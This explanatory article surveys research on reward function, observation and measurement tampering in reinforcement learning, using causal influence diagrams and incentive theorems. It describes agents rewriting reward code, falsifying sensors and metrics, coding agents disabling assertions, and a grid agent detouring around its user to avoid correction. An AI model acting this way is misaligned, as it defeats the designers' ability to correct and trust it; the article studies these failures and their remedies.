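# Reward tampering, delusion boxes and measurement tampering compared

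## What are the three kinds of tampering, and how is an incentive to tamper identified?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the *agent* learns from a number, the *reward*, that it receives as it acts. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick each action, given what it has observed so far. Learning moves the policy towards actions that bring more total reward. Designers use the reward as a stand-in for the task, so a delivery robot should earn a high total only if the parcels arrive.

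However, the reward comes from a physical process. Sensors take readings, a program turns them into a number, and often a person corrects the program or scores the agent. The agent acts in the same world as this process, so it may find ways to raise the reward by interfering with the process instead of doing the task. Such interference is called tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent improperly changes the function that computes its reward, that function's output, or the feedback that trains the function. In *observation tampering*, it falsifies the observations that the reward function takes as input. In *measurement tampering*, it falsifies the multiple measurements that an evaluator uses to decide whether the desired outcome occurred. An evaluator is a person or system that judges the agent, using observations that may differ from the agent's own.

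Each of these ends with a high score and no parcels, but a different link breaks in each case. Protecting one link can leave the others open to tampering.

### From the state of the world to the next choice

The textbook model of an agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step *t*, the world is in a state S<sub>t</sub> and the agent takes an action A<sub>t</sub>. The next state depends on S<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub> and chance. A reward function assigns a number R<sub>t</sub> to each state. The model cannot represent tampering, because the reward function receives the true state and never changes.

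Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drop both assumptions. They distinguish the reward function the designers have in mind from the one running on the computer at time *t*. The running function produces the *observed reward*, which the agent receives. The function in the designers' minds would produce the *intended reward*, which encourages the task itself. An agent that maximises reward maximises the observed reward, which can diverge from the intended reward if the agent's actions alter the running function.

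The other change is *partial observability*: neither the agent nor the reward function has access to the full state, and each must work from an observation, such as a camera image or a position reading. The link between the world and the observation then becomes something that the agent can disturb. The whole loop runs like this:

state → observation → reward function → reward → the agent's next choice → next state

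For simplicity, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mostly let the agent and the reward function share one observation. An agent that spoils a shared observation also loses information it may need to collect further reward. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can spoil that camera and keep its own view, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger.

An evaluator adds a second chain beside the loop, running from state to measurements to judgement. The judgement may serve as the reward or as feedback that trains the reward function. It may also play no part in training and be used only to decide whether people keep using the system. In each case, the agent may have good evidence that the parcels are in a ditch while every reading on the evaluator's screen shows a completed delivery.

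### Where each kind of tampering strikes

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues define reward function tampering in terms of the user's assumptions. The user assumes that certain conditions will hold, for instance that nobody edits the program and that corrections reach it unaltered, and hopes that the running reward function will then match the intended one, at least eventually. The agent tampers if it influences the running function by making one of these conditions fail. An agent that asks its user a question and receives a correction also causes its reward function to change, but it has not tampered because it has broken none of the conditions.

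Some of their examples are real and others are hypothetical. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets players execute arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable player could use it to set the score directly. In experiments from 1954, rats pressed a button that stimulated their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and forgot to eat and sleep. A future agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that gives every outcome the maximum reward.

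Observation tampering corrupts the inputs to the reward function rather than the function itself. A self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. An agent that simply turns its head also changes the relation between the world and its camera image, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it takes this relation outside its intended range. They define the relation in terms of the features that matter to the task, so that it covers cases such as an agent holding a photograph in front of the lens. The camera still accurately records what is in front of it, but the image no longer carries information about the parcels. The extreme case is Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before it receives them.

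Measurement tampering affects the information the evaluator receives. The evaluator relies on several measurements, each normally a good sign that the outcome has occurred, and the agent makes them all favorable without bringing the outcome about. The agent's own observations can remain accurate. Roger and colleagues provided a definition of measurement tampering and datasets for studying it in 2023.

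The kind of tampering depends on how the equipment is used. Taping a photograph over a camera lens is observation tampering if the camera feeds the reward function, and measurement tampering if it feeds a guard's monitor. If the guard's verdict is itself the reward, it is both. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a study of how neural networks might learn and preserve care for others, counts a falsified report as tampering with the reward function's input. In the terms used above, that depends on who or what reads the report. Whether a change counts as reward function tampering also depends on the role of the part that was changed, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge. A bare Markov decision process doesn't specify which part of the environment is "the reward function", so it doesn't contain enough information to determine whether an agent that altered that part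 was tampering.

### Tampering and exploiting a badly written reward function

An agent can also collect unearned reward while every part of the reward system works as designed. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dirt it picks up, and it learns to empty its bag on the carpet and pick the dirt up again. The sensor weighs real dirt and the program adds the points correctly, but the rule rewarded the wrong thing from the start. Researchers call this specification gaming, and they use "reward hacking" more broadly for high reward earned in a way the designer would not want.

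Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering by whether the agent influences the reward process. An agent games the reward function if it visits states that the function already rewards too highly. It tampers if it alters the function or the relation between the world and the function's input. The distinction is not quite clean, because they also class observation tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which a false input makes an otherwise intact function give the wrong reward. Still, removing an agent's incentive to tamper would not stop it from gaming the function, for example by emptying the bag on the carpet.

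Reports about current coding agents often group reward tampering and measurement tampering together. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes both as failures in which optimisation exploits the feedback channel and produces illusory gains, and it lists agents that disabled assertions, leaked labels or falsified intermediate metrics. These acts belong in different categories. An agent that disables an assertion, a line of code that checks a result, changes the function that scores its work. Falsified metrics are corrupted measurements if an evaluator relies on them. An agent that only reads the leaked answers and submits them has changed neither the scoring function nor its input, so this is closer to gaming.

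The older names are also used inconsistently. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use "wireheading" to mean an agent interfering with the code or output of its reward function. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists wireheading separately from reward tampering and counts sensor manipulation as wireheading.

| Name in the literature | Case it refers to |
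|---|---|
| Wireheading | Usually reward function tampering; sometimes observation tampering as well |
| Feedback tampering | Reward function tampering, by way of the feedback that trains the function |
| RF-input tampering | Observation tampering |
| Delusion box problem | Observation tampering |
| Reward tampering | Reward function and observation tampering together in Everitt, Hutter and colleagues; elsewhere often the former alone |

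### One example drawn three times

In this invented example, an agent chooses once whether to work or tamper. If it works, it succeeds with probability 0.7 and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it tampers, it never succeeds but always receives a reward of 1.

| Decision | Chance of success | Expected observed reward | Expected intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
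| Tamper | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tampering raises the agent's observed reward by 0.3 and lowers its intended reward by 0.7. A more skilled agent would gain less by tampering, but even at a success rate of 0.99 it would still earn slightly more observed reward by tampering than by doing the work.

Nothing so far specifies how the agent tampers. Specifying this requires a *causal influence diagram*, a graph that represents a decision problem. It has three types of node: decision nodes for the agent's choices, utility nodes for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it decides. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

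In the drawings below, D is the decision, S is success, O is the observation that the reward function receives, and R is the reward, which is the utility node. The agent observes nothing before it decides, so no arrow enters D.

```
Corrupted reward function (F)

  D ----> S ----> O ----> R
  |                       ^
  +---------> F ----------+

Corrupted observation (C = condition of the camera)

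  D ----> S ----> O ----> R
  |               ^
  +-----> C ------+

Corrupted measurements (M1, M2; J = evaluator's judgement)

  D ----> S ----> M1, M2 ----> J ----> R
  |                 ^
  +-----------------+
```

With a corrupted reward function, the observation is accurate, but tampering changes F from "give reward 1 for observed success" to "always give reward 1". With a corrupted observation, the reward function stays fixed, so it needs no node. The agent tampers by covering the camera with a picture of success, which makes O equal 1 whatever happened. With corrupted measurements, two instruments send readings to an evaluator, who declares success only if both read 1. The readings are accurate if the agent works on the task, but tampering makes both of them 1.

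The agent's decisions and rewards alone can't distinguish these cases, because all of them have the same table of rewards. The graphs show how the cases respond differently to an intervention. If an engineer moves the reward program into memory that the agent cannot write to, the arrow from D to F disappears, and an agent in the top graph returns to its intended task. The same change does not stop an agent from covering a camera or falsifying a pair of instruments.

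### The instrumental control incentive

According to *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an agent has a reason to control a variable if controlling it would be useful and the agent's decision can affect it. The paper's example is a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Controlling attendance or the number of students who fall ill would be useful, because both affect the results. But the lecturer can only decide whether to put the lecture online, which affects attendance and not illness, so the lecturer has a reason to control only attendance.

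An earlier definition, the "intervention incentive" in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), required only that an agent would benefit from magically controlling a variable. Carey and colleagues object that, under this definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when no move could bring that about.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, combine the two steps in the *instrumental control incentive*. They first turn the diagram into a full model, in which every variable other than the decision is a fixed function of the variables that point to it and of some independent random noise. This makes it possible to ask what a variable would have been, under the same noise, had the agent decided otherwise. Write X<sub>d</sub> for the value that X would have taken under decision *d*,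 and 𝒰 for total utility. Then 𝒰 with the subscript X<sub>d</sub> is the utility that results if X takes this alternative value while the agent's actual decision continues to act on the world by every route that does not run through X. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq 0$$

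Here **pa**<sup>D</sup> stands for what the agent observes before it decides, and 𝔼 for the expected value. Carey and colleagues require the inequality to hold for some alternative decision *d* in some situation with positive probability. This means the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X when its expected utility would change if X alone responded as though the agent had decided differently. Statisticians call this change a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that travels through one intermediate variable.

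The invented example shows the definition at work. The only optimal policy is to tamper, with an expected utility of 1. Take the top drawing, and let F alone respond as though the agent had worked. The function is then the ordinary one. The agent has still spent its time on tampering, so there is no success to observe, and the reward is 0. Since 0 differs from 1, there is an incentive on F. Now let S alone respond as though the agent had worked. Success occurs seven times in ten, but the altered function pays 1 regardless, and expected utility stays at 1. There is no incentive on success. The remaining cases work out in the same way:

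| Corrupted channel | Variable that responds as if the agent had worked | Expected reward | Incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | F (function) | 0 | Yes |
| Reward function | O (observation) | 1 | No |
| Observation | C (camera) | 0 | Yes |
| Observation | O (observation) | 0.7 | Yes |
| Measurements | M1 (one instrument) | 0.7 | Yes |
| Measurements | J (judgement) | 0.7 | Yes |
| Any of them | S (success) | 1 | No |

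### The path theorem

These calculations needed the full model, with every function and probability. In practice a designer seldom knows those and may know only which things affect which. Everitt, Carey and colleagues therefore prove a theorem about the bare graph. A diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if at least one full model that fits the diagram contains such an incentive. The theorem states that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node:

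D ⇢ X ⇢ U

The proof has two directions. Suppose first that no such path exists. Then either no directed path leads from D to X, or none leads from X to any utility node. If D cannot reach X, X has the same value whatever the agent decides, so replacing X with X<sub>d</sub> changes nothing. If X cannot reach a utility node, the replacement may change X but not the utility. Either way, the expected difference in utility is zero for any functions and probabilities.

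Now suppose there is a path. We need only one model in which the incentive appears. In this model, every variable takes the value 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X alone responds as though the agent had chosen 0, every later variable on the path is also 0, including utility. The two utilities differ, so this model contains the incentive.

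A designer can use the theorem to remove an incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so a path runs from the decision through the opinions to the reward, and the system may do better by making its users more predictable. The designer cannot stop posts from influencing people, but can reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. No path then leads from the changed opinions to a utility node, so the system has no incentive to influence the user's opinions. Carey and colleagues warn that removing the incentive has practical value only if no other variable acts as a proxy for the opinions. If the prediction model reflected the effects of earlier posts, the manipulation would return.

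Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that when an observation affects utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative about something else. For example, a path through a camera that only the agent uses gives the agent a reason to clean the lens.

### What the theorem leaves open

If the path is missing, the theorem rules out the incentive, whatever the functions, the probabilities or the agent's abilities. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one variable *can* depend on another, and the actual function may not use it. All the diagrams above have a path from D through S to R, so the theorem allows an incentive on success, but with the example's numbers there is none. This is why Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use diagrams only to assert that an instrumental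 goal is absent.

A finding of no incentive is also reliable only if the graph is correct. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give two diagrams that agree on every probability under every policy, although one omits a real causal arrow from X to utility. Only the complete diagram shows the incentive on X, and data about behaviour and outcomes would not have exposed the omission. If an engineer forgets that the agent can write to maintenance staff who can reach the reward program, the graph will leave out that route and may wrongly show no incentive to tamper.

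The theorem does not cover how strong an incentive is. If the success rate rises from 0.7 to 0.999, the advantage of tampering falls from 0.3 to 0.001, but the graphs do not change. The definition also applies to one variable at a time, so it can miss an incentive to falsify several instruments together. Suppose that the evaluator accepted a success if *either* instrument read 1. If M1 alone responded as though the agent had worked, the falsified M2 would still secure the reward, and the same is true with the instruments exchanged. Under the definition, there is then no incentive on either instrument alone, although the agent's entire reward comes from falsifying the pair. Measurement tampering usually involves several instruments, so an analyst who computes the incentives should treat them as one variable.

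The theorem covers a single decision, but most agents make many. One can treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision, or analyse one action at a time, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do in *MONA*. Their method trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, and never on the rewards from later actions. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from an action to all later states and rewards, so the agent may have an incentive to disable a sensor now to gain more reward later. Under MONA, later rewards are not utility nodes for the present action, so paths to them create no incentive. A path to the overseer's forecast remains, so the agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer. *MONA* also concedes that an agent might stumble into sabotage that raises its reward, even if it had no incentive to seek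 it.

An ordinary influence diagram has only one decision-maker, and *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) states that strategic interaction requires a diagram with several agents. In the diagram of corrupted measurements, the evaluator's judgement J is a chance node that follows a fixed rule, so the diagram cannot represent an evaluator who suspects tampering and decides to inspect the instruments.

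The analysis also misses side effects, for a different reason. An agent may have to cut through a cable to reach its goal, and the cable may happen to power the evaluator's camera. If no utility depends on the camera, there is no instrumental control incentive on it, even though every optimal policy disables it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a broader notion that counts such effects. By their definition, a system has an incentive to influence people's preferences if every optimal policy makes those preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had stayed inactive. In one example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant scores outcomes only by that initial ambition. The best policy is to encourage him, after which he dislikes the life he has. The assistant causes this change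 in his preferences but gains nothing from it. The broader notion is the relevant one for predicting whether a camera will survive. The narrower notion identifies the cases in which the agent benefits from the damage, and so would have reason to look for another way to cause it if the first one failed.

### Incentive and intention

An incentive on a variable also differs from an intention to bring about a particular value of it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention through the reasons for a choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it with that outcome guaranteed. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money had been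 certain anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car's destruction had been certain anyway. The full definition requires the smallest set of outcomes that passes this test, and applies only to the chance circumstances in which those outcomes made the difference.

In the invented example, the agent has an incentive to alter the reward function. It tampers, but working would be just as good if F were certain to pay 1 regardless, so the agent also intends to alter the function. Strictly, it intends this only in the three cases out of ten in which honest work would have failed.

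A small change to the example shows that an agent can have the incentive without the intention. Suppose the attempt to alter the reward function F works only half the time and otherwise leaves F unaltered. Tampering now earns 0.5 on average and working earns 0.7, so the optimal agent works. It still has an instrumental control incentive on F. If F alone responded as though the agent had tampered, the agent would receive 1 half the time and its ordinary 0.7 the other half, an average of 0.85 rather than 0.7. But the agent does not intend to keep F unaltered. If F were guaranteed to stay unaltered, tampering would earn nothing, so the agent would still prefer to work. If the agent were instead guaranteed the success that work would have brought, tampering would earn 0.85, more than working does, so success is the agent's reason for working.

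An optimal agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the reward function and still leave the function alone. The incentive means that controlling the function through the decision would change the agent's utility, for better or worse. Ward and colleagues prove that intention nevertheless has the same graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. Without this path, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the variable and cannot intend any of its outcomes.

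## When does an agent gain by changing its own reward function?

An agent that acts only once gains by changing its reward function if the new function gives the result a higher reward. Most agents act many times, so the change also affects their later behavior. Users change reward functions too, often for good reasons, so a model of tampering has to include the user's corrections as well as the agent's interference.

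### A reward function that can change

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to do this. Write Θ<sub>t</sub> for the reward function running at time *t*, and Θ<sub>∗</sub> for the one the designers intend, which never changes. The observed and intended rewards are then:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\,\Theta_*)$$

The probability distribution P(Θ<sub>t+1</sub> | Θ<sub>t</sub>, Θ<sub>∗</sub>, S<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>) describes how the running reward function changes from one step to the next. It depends on the intended reward function because a user who knows what they want will correct the program towards it. It depends on the state and the action because the agent can receive, avoid or overwrite those corrections. A set of permitted state-action pairs represents the conditions that an agent breaks when it tampers.

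Two paths lead from an action to the next reward:

```
Doing the task:   A1 ----> S2 ----> R2
Tampering:        A1 ----> Θ2 ----> R2
```

The path criterion allows for an incentive along the lower path as well as the upper one. A *standard agent*, which maximises the sum of its observed rewards, may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. One exception is when the function already gives every state the maximum reward, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing it.

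### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the model with a small grid. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area.

```
  .          Agent    wall      goal    goal
  .          User     .         goal    goal
  .          .        Diamond   Rock    .
  rock +/-   .        .         .       Rock
  dia. +/-   .        .         .       .
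```

At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area times a diamond parameter, plus the number of rocks there times a rock parameter. The agent can switch these parameters between −1 and +1 by standing on the two tiles on the left. The parameters start reversed, so the program rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user sets both parameters correctly. The designers require the agent not to walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles.

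| In the goal area | Starting function | Both parameters at +1 | Intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One diamond and two rocks | 1 | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything. It observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1. The trip to the parameter tile takes a fixed number of moves, but the agent observes the extra reward at every later step, so tampering increases its total observed reward if the episode is long enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states that a standard agent is certain to tamper if some action fixes all future rewards at a level high enough that their total exceeds what any untampered course could bring. This nearly restates the problem, but it shows that the agent needs no motive beyond maximising reward.

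The same arithmetic applies when the changing reward function is a person's preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later exposure at +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him if it has more than two steps.

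The next table compares the standard agent with four alternatives that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse. "TI" means time-inconsistency, a change in the agent's preferred policy from one step to the next. The last column follows from the grid's reward formula.

| Agent | How it scores a plan | What it does in the grid | Final intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | By whichever function is running when each reward arrives | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything | −1 |
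| TI-considering | By its present function, expecting its later actions to follow later functions | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | By its present function, as if its later actions would follow it too | Crosses the user's square, receives the correction and gathers the diamond | 1 |
| Direct-learning | By the intended function, which it infers from the user's behaviour | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers the diamond | 1 |
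| Counterfactual | By the function that would be running if a fixed, safe policy had acted instead | Predicts that function and gathers the diamond | 1 |

The TI-considering agent never tampers to make its reward easier to earn, but it does worse by the designers' standard than the agent that tampers this way, because it faithfully pursues a wrong goal.

### Scoring the future by the present reward function

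Both TI designs use *current-reward-function optimisation*. An agent that plans at time *k* evaluates future states with the function it has at time *k*, so its objective changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

The agent cannot influence Θ<sub>k</sub>, because that function is already in place when the agent acts. It can still influence later functions, but they no longer determine the score.

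Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. Alongside its ordinary work, it searches for a proof that switching to some new code would bring higher expected utility than keeping its current code and continuing to search, and it switches only once it has that proof. It may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is an improvement according to the old function.

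Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases expected value. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement of a strict increase. It proves that even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every modification it makes leaves it acting optimally by its original utility function. This guarantee covers only the course of events that the agent's own policy produces, so the modified agent might act badly in situations it should never reach.

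One example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, it types the command, because no other policy can give a higher total. If it scores all future steps by its present function, it predicts that the command would leave it with no reason to prefer one move over another. It would then win fewer games, so the command scores worse under its present function. The theorem does not rule out the agent hacking the chessboard program to report false wins, which would corrupt the function's input without changing the function.

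### Why one agent resists correction and the other does not

An agent that scores plans by its current reward function has to predict what it will do later. If its reward function changes, its behaviour will change too. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. A TI-considering agent includes such reversals in its plans. It works backwards from the last step, predicting what it would do at each step under the reward function it would have by then.

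The agent starts the grid with a reward function that values each rock at 1 and the diamond at −1. Crossing the user's square corrects the function, so the agent's later self will put the diamond in the goal area and keep the rocks out, which the current function scores at −1 per step. If the agent goes around the user, its later self will gather both rocks, for a score of 2 per step. Going around takes at least two extra moves but brings 3 more per step for the rest of the episode, so the agent avoids the correction. It does so even though its current function is wrong, because it has only that function to judge the correction by.

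A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will control all its later actions and keep using its current reward function. It therefore expects to end with two rocks in the goal area and a score of 2 per step, whether or not it meets the user. Since a detour around the user wouldn't raise that score, the agent takes the shorter route across the user's square. The user then corrects the function, and the agent replans with the new one and gathers the diamond. It doesn't visit the parameter tiles, because under its plan this would use extra moves and gain nothing.

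However, the agent has no reason to seek the correction either. It meets the user only because the user stands on the shortest route. If the user stood in the far corner, the agent would gather rocks. It is also indifferent to damage, so it may ruin its own circuits by accident. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that an agent that ignores how self-modification affects its later actions values a plan equally with or without a modification.

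Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found the same trade-off in common learning algorithms. They studied what an algorithm learns if something overrides the agent's chosen actions, such as a supervisor or a damaged motor. Q-learning estimates the value Q of an action *a* in a state *s* from the immediate reward and the best action available in the next state:

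$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here γ discounts later reward. The equation doesn't include the overrides, so Q-learning converges on the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. The agent has no incentive to disable the supervisor, but it also doesn't learn to protect its motors. Evolution strategies, which search directly for policies with a high total reward, do take overrides into account and may favour policies that hide from the supervisor.

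Everitt, Hutter and colleagues infer that Q-learning agents may be TI-ignoring by nature, but being TI-ignoring is only half of the design. A Q-learner that trains on its observed rewards can still learn to visit the parameter tiles, because its training data includes the higher rewards that follow.

The choice between the two designs depends on whether accidentally changing a good reward function is a greater danger than keeping a bad one. Carroll and colleagues call keeping a bad one "reward lock-in". For example, if a user already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, and the system always scores by those initial preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. They compared eight objectives for agents whose users' preferences change, and found that each either rewards undesirable influence or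 is so cautious that inaction is often the only optimal behaviour.

Resistance can affect more than the agent's reward function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that an agent meant to learn its utility function gradually may modify itself to stop learning. It may also switch off exploration if trying unfamiliar actions lowers its expected utility.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes removing the resistance by changing the goal. It gives each action two versions, one that rejects an update and one that accepts it. Both versions earn the value that the action would have under the old goal if the agent rejected the update, and the accepting version also earns a small bonus δ. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. In the grid, the agent would have no reason to detour around the user, because it could cross the user's square and reject the correction without penalty, and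 the bonus makes it accept. The construction relies on the agent being able to reject updates without penalty.

### A working algorithm

Most of this work is theoretical, but *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the principle into an algorithm that wraps around an ordinary learner. The learner keeps a model of its reward function. If an observed reward disagrees with the model, the algorithm trains two copies of the learner, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both policies using the learner's current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

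They tested the method on several tasks, including a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The unprotected learner exploited the switch, while the protected one performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if no score differs from the true intended return by more than ε, the algorithm rejects every experience that would lower that return by more than 2ε. The bound is 2ε because each of the two scores can be wrong by ε.

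The method needs initial data without tampering, which came from a copy of the grid with no switch. A learner using this method is closer to a TI-considering agent, because it forecasts how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present values. If it had learned to value rocks from the initial data, the same test could lead it to reject a user's genuine correction.

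### Three assumptions

The results for both TI designs depend on three assumptions that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state about what the reward function can affect and reveal. Each assumption corresponds to missing arrows in the causal influence diagram.

The running reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function's code and cooperate only with programs that reward cooperation, the agent may rewrite its function to win their help, because their help would score well under its current function.

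The running reward functions must also be *uninformative*, meaning that they don't help an agent that already knows the current state and action predict what will happen next. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent may change its reward function as an experiment, because the user's reaction could reveal something useful.

Finally, the function must be *state-based*, meaning that its score for a future state depends only on that state and not on which function is running by then. If the present function in the grid gave a bonus for every step on which the rock parameter was −1, the agent would have a reason to switch it to −1.

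Designers could deliberately break the last assumption by penalizing self-modification. Everitt, Filan and colleagues argue that such a penalty is unnecessary for an agent that foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current reward function. A penalty could also rule out useful changes, such as making the agent's code faster without otherwise changing its behavior.

Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The function counts as preserved if every action the agent's later self finds optimal is also optimal under the present function, so the agent can tolerate an update that only breaks a tie between optimal actions. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, and this result requires only privacy and state-based scoring. Such an agent plans as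 if it would never observe later reward functions, so it can't plan to learn from them.

### Learning a reward function that the agent cannot influence

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but doesn't plan for them. An agent can plan for corrections if it treats the right reward function as an unknown fact about the world and tries to learn it. The danger is that the agent may influence what it learns.

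Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a learning process by the probability it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history *h* of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if these probabilities have the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where μ ranges over the possible environments. The agent's actions can give it evidence about which environment it is in, but they cannot change which reward function goes with each environment.

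In the main example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals an already settled fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. This process is called *riggable* because the agent can push the expected result in one direction.

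In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is *unriggable*. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on which one the child asks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe uninfluenceable learning as learning whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does, but strictly that is only unriggability, the weaker property.

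An agent can gain by influencing an unriggable process, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent receives the reward function for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it may choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when the other colour wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function in a large enough set of environments.

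Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose a child's reward function depends on which parent it asks about a career. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child loses 1 point for asking the mother under either reward function. The child still asks her because it then receives 9 points instead of 1, even though asking the father would have scored higher under either function.

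Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on a grid version of the problem. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent's reward function was an even mixture of the two careers until it asked a parent, so it avoided both parents and took the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own reward function but −0.1 by the correct one. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

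### Direct learning

A *direct-learning* agent tries to maximise the intended reward itself. It starts with a probability for each possible Θ<sub>∗</sub> and updates these by Bayes' rule as the user provides data, such as corrections or demonstrations. Editing the running program would not help it, because that program does not define its goal. If the user's data meet conditions like the three assumptions above, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended function, which is why it goes to the user first in the grid.

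Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that an agent that forms its best guess at the intended function and then plans with that guess is TI-ignoring, so it has no incentive to ask what that function is. A direct-learning agent has to account for what it would learn during each possible course of action.

The main drawback is that the designer must specify the *likelihood*, the probability of each user action given each possible intended reward function. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the designer has specified that users who want diamonds ask for them nine times in ten, while users who want rocks ask for diamonds one time in ten. When the user asks for diamonds, the probability that they want diamonds rises to 0.9. If the designer had specified that both groups ask for diamonds equally often, that probability would stay at 0.5 and the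 agent would ignore the request.

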